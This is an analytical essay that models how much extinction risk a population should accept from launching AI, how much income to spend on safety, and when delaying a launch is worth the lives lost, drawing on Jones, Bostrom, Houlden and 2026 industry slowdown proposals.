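At a 10% risk, a selfish population that expects longer lives should launch AI and spend nearly a sixth of its income on making the launch safer. At 30%, it should refuse AI if it can, but if others will build AI regardless, it should spend more than a quarter of its income on safety. So people can consistently oppose building AI and ask for the largest safety budget.

Spending can also change whether going ahead is worthwhile, because the cut-off applies to the risk that remains at launch. If spending could remove half the risk, a population with a 29% cut-off could accept an initial risk of up to 58%, ignoring the cost of the spending. If it could remove only a tenth, the limit would be about 32%.

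In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks developers can make the risks of AI very small, so how they build it matters as well as whether they do. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even the standards Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". They disagree about how much of the danger careful work can remove, which evidence about people's preferences can't settle.

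### Longer life raises both numbers

Jones bases his spending result on what Americans' lives are worth now, without the benefits of AI. If AI lengthened life, survival would be more valuable, so safety would be too.

The cut-off shows how much more. If W₀ is welfare without AI and W₁ is welfare after a successful launch, the cut-off is δ* = 1 − W₀/W₁. Rearranging gives

W₁ / W₀ = 1 / (1 − δ*).

A cut-off of 29% therefore means life after a successful launch is worth 1.41 times life without AI. Multiplying the value of surviving in the spending equation by that ratio gives the last column below. The percentages apply to a 1% risk in Jones's own equation, or to a 10% risk when all ten years count.

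| What a successful launch brings | Value of life compared with no AI | Cut-off risk | Best share of GDP for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit | 1 | 0% | 15.8% |
| 10% growth | 1.05 | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 1.41 | 29% | 19.5% |
| A life worth twice as much | 2 | 50% | 23.2% |
| A life worth three times as much | 3 | 67% | 27.4% |

Jones gets similar results. He suggests that valuing a life at $15 million might reflect some of AI's benefits, such as longer lives, and his best budget at that value is 20.2%. His best budget with one future generation included is 29.5%, which is close to the figure for a life worth three times as much.

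Adding a future generation doesn't raise the cut-off the way longer life does. Most of those people would have been born without AI, so a launch puts their lives at risk without being the reason they exist. A higher value of a statistical life similarly increases the best safety budget without raising the cut-off. People will accept more risk only when they have more to gain from AI, but anything that makes survival more valuable gives them a reason to spend more on safety.

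The people who would accept the most risk also may not be those who would pay the most to reduce it. If a successful launch added 20 years of life, an 80-year-old would then have about 29 years at stake and a 20-year-old about 79. The 20-year-old would accept much less risk and has more reason to pay for safety.

### When safety costs time

Society can pay for safety research without changing the date it launches AI, but a delay postpones the benefits along with the danger. The hope of living longer is then a reason to hurry, because some people will die before AI can help them.

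Suppose that launching now would kill everyone with probability δ₀, and launching in a year would do so with probability δ₁. A share m of the living would die of ordinary causes during that year, and AI would have saved a fraction a of them. Leaving aside those whom AI couldn't save, a person's chance of reaching the longer life is 1 − δ₀ if society launches now and (1 − ma) · (1 − δ₁) if it waits. The two chances are equal when

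δ₀ − δ₁ = m · a · (1 − δ₁).

Delaying AI by a year leaves people alive today better off on balance if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about the share of them who would die during that year but whom AI would have saved.

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would have saved all of them, and launching a year later carried a 10% risk, the delay would need to lower the risk by 0.68 percentage points to offset those deaths. If AI would have saved half of them, 0.34 points would be enough.

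These deaths may come after the year of waiting. If treatments would arrive five years after a launch, delaying the launch by a year means they arrive six years after the original date, and people who die during that extra year miss them. The fact that nobody could cure everyone on launch day is therefore a weak reason to discount these deaths.

The length of the new life nearly cancels out of the calculation when everyone would get the same one. A 1,400-year life makes extinction a greater loss, but it makes a death during the delay a greater loss in the same proportion. Delay would be easier to justify if AI offered only 20 extra years. A person saved by AI would gain 20 years, while the average person would lose 60 years to extinction, so the fall in risk needed to justify delay would be about a third as large, or 0.23 points.

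The next table gives the highest risk at which a later launch would be as good as launching now. It assumes that a launch brings a 1,400-year life, that people have no time preference, and that life is no better afterward. It also counts the ordinary years people live while waiting.

| Risk if launched now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | Never as good | Never as good |
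| 5% | 4.3% | 3.7% | Never as good |
| 10% | 9.4% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 14.4% |

The last column is slightly too favorable to waiting, because the death rate of a fixed group rises as its members age. An average also hides large differences between ages. To prefer waiting a year over accepting a 10% risk now, a 40-year-old would need the wait to reduce the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, and an 84-year-old by nearly 7.

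Bostrom finds that discounting can favor either waiting or launching sooner, and the same is true here. If the risk is 10% and life after the launch is no better than now, a person with a 3% time preference would accept a year's delay that cut the risk by only 0.3 percentage points. If life after the launch is twice as good, the delay would have to cut the risk by 1.8 points, because an impatient person minds waiting for the better life.

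How long to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, people alive today should launch at once, because waiting lowers the risk too little. If it removes 10% each year, they should wait about 11 years, or somewhat less if we account for the group aging. If it removes 50%, they should wait a little over four years. Bostrom usually gets shorter waits from his models, partly because he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual rate. At a 2.5% death rate, the 11-year wait shrinks to about eight months.

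He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, when they can study it directly before releasing it. A year of waiting at that point would improve safety more than a year of waiting now, and about as many lives would be lost during it.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He acknowledged what was at stake for the sick, writing that his father had died a few years before a cure for his illness arrived. His main claim, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

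If the extinction risk is 10%, a two-year delay is worthwhile for the living if it brings the risk below 8.8%. A great reduction would surely be larger than that. Halving the risk would provide about four times the benefit needed to justify the delay. But if the risk is below about 1.4%, a two-year delay isn't worthwhile for the living even if it makes AI perfectly safe. Amodei's "something" also includes outcomes other than extinction, so part of the reduction he expects may not be in the chance that everyone dies.

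His slowdown would probably cause fewer deaths than assumed in the table. He wants slower progress rather than a halt, and scientists could keep using existing models for medical research. Only the treatments that need more capable systems would come later.

A much longer slowdown is harder to justify by the interests of the living alone. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, under an international agreement that includes the United States and China. At a 5% risk, the living would lose more from ten more years of waiting than they could gain. At 20%, they would benefit if the plan brought the risk below about 14%.

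The proposals since September call for shorter delays or delays with no fixed length. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on capability limits that they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would start. Tying the delay to evidence makes sense because, in Bostrom's models, launching early when safety tests go well and late when they go badly does better than launching on any fixed date. But a milestone that ignores deaths during the delay could keep people waiting after further delay does more harm than good.

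A week later, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. About 7 million people die in six weeks. Even if all AI progress stopped for that long, and AI would otherwise have saved all of them, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered a 10% risk by about 0.07 percentage points.

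In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically, that AI would need six more generations of self-improvement to reach a critical level, so the waits would total 84 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, these would total 12 to 18 months, roughly what he asked for in September, provided that other research didn't continue at full speed in the meantime.

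Some AI development would continue during a slowdown. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Anthropic hasn't stopped its smaller research projects, although it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and is moving more than 100 other employees. Google has released four new frontier models since mid-October. When one company slows down alone, people alive today lose little, because its rivals will develop medical treatments almost as soon. They may also gain little, because a rival's system could still kill them.

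Governments could make everyone wait, but the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Bostrom lists ways a pause could raise the risk. Work might move to less careful developers, or chips and algorithms might keep improving so that AI advances in one dangerous leap when the pause ends. If a pause does raise the risk, so that δ₁ is higher than δ₀, the argument against it doesn't need to count the deaths avoided by hurrying.

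Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before each threshold. People alive today might lose less from this than from a general delay, if a system below the limit could still develop most of the treatments.

### Growth without AI, and the choice between time and money

Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma'* extends Jones's simplest model, in which consumption stops growing whenever AI is off. Houlden lets consumption grow by 2% a year without AI. With γ close to 1, AI growth of 10% and an annual extinction risk of 1%, the optimal length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk that society accepts falls from about 31% to 14%. With γ at 2, this change means society should not run AI at all.

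Houlden then models a six-month pause for an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. The best case improves welfare by 3.27%, while some others reduce it by around 0.4%.

When society can choose the length of the pause, his results include a five-year pause, which lowers the annual risk to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause, which lowers it to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. With the corrected code, some pause is best in certain cases, so the original table is weak evidence against pausing.

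A low γ favors pausing in his model because society would run AI for decades, so even a small fall in the annual risk adds up. But in Jones's one-time gamble with longer life, a low γ makes waiting harder to justify, because extra wealth keeps more of its value and people lose more by postponing economic growth. For people to accept a year's delay before a launch with a 10% risk, the delay must reduce that risk by about 0.9 percentage points when γ is close to 1 and 0.45 points when γ is 2.

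Pauses in Houlden's analysis lose growth but not lives, since he leaves longer life out of this part. He also assumes that risk falls simply because time passes. He admits that a pause would achieve nothing without investment in safety, but leaves the question of how much to invest for later work.

Time and money can still be roughly compared. With no time preference, a year's delay before a launch with a 10% risk is about as bad for the living as losing 0.6% of the population. At $10 million a life, that is about $60,000 a person, or 70% of a year's American GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much would lower a 10% risk by nearly 2 percentage points. Americans should therefore prefer a year's delay to spending only if the delay would lower the risk by more than that. The curve is a guess, though, and $10 million is too low for people who expect much longer lives.

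### Which assumptions matter

Curvature over life-years, or how fast extra years lose value as life gets longer, may matter as much as any of these. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to double their remaining life or die at once. He uses a curvature of 0.26, which he calls typical of research in health economics. At that value, and with no time preference, people would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining years, compared with 50% if every year counted equally.

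The curvature of utility over consumption, γ, also affects how much to spend on safety, because giving up income hurts more when γ is high. For a 1% risk in Jones's equation, the best share of GDP to spend on safety falls from 18% when γ is 1 to 14% when γ is 3.

| Change in assumption | Highest risk worth accepting | Best safety budget | Case for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More growth or better medicine without AI | Lower | Same or higher | Stronger |
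| Higher time preference | Lower with longer life, slightly higher for growth alone | Lower | Stronger if life after launch is no better, weaker if it is much better |
| Higher curvature over consumption | Lower | Lower | Stronger with longer life, weaker in Houlden's model |
| Higher curvature over life-years | Lower | Lower | Stronger |
| Higher chance that AI lengthens life | Higher | Higher | Weaker |
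| Faster safety progress | No change | Higher at first, then lower | Stronger, but very fast progress shortens the best wait |
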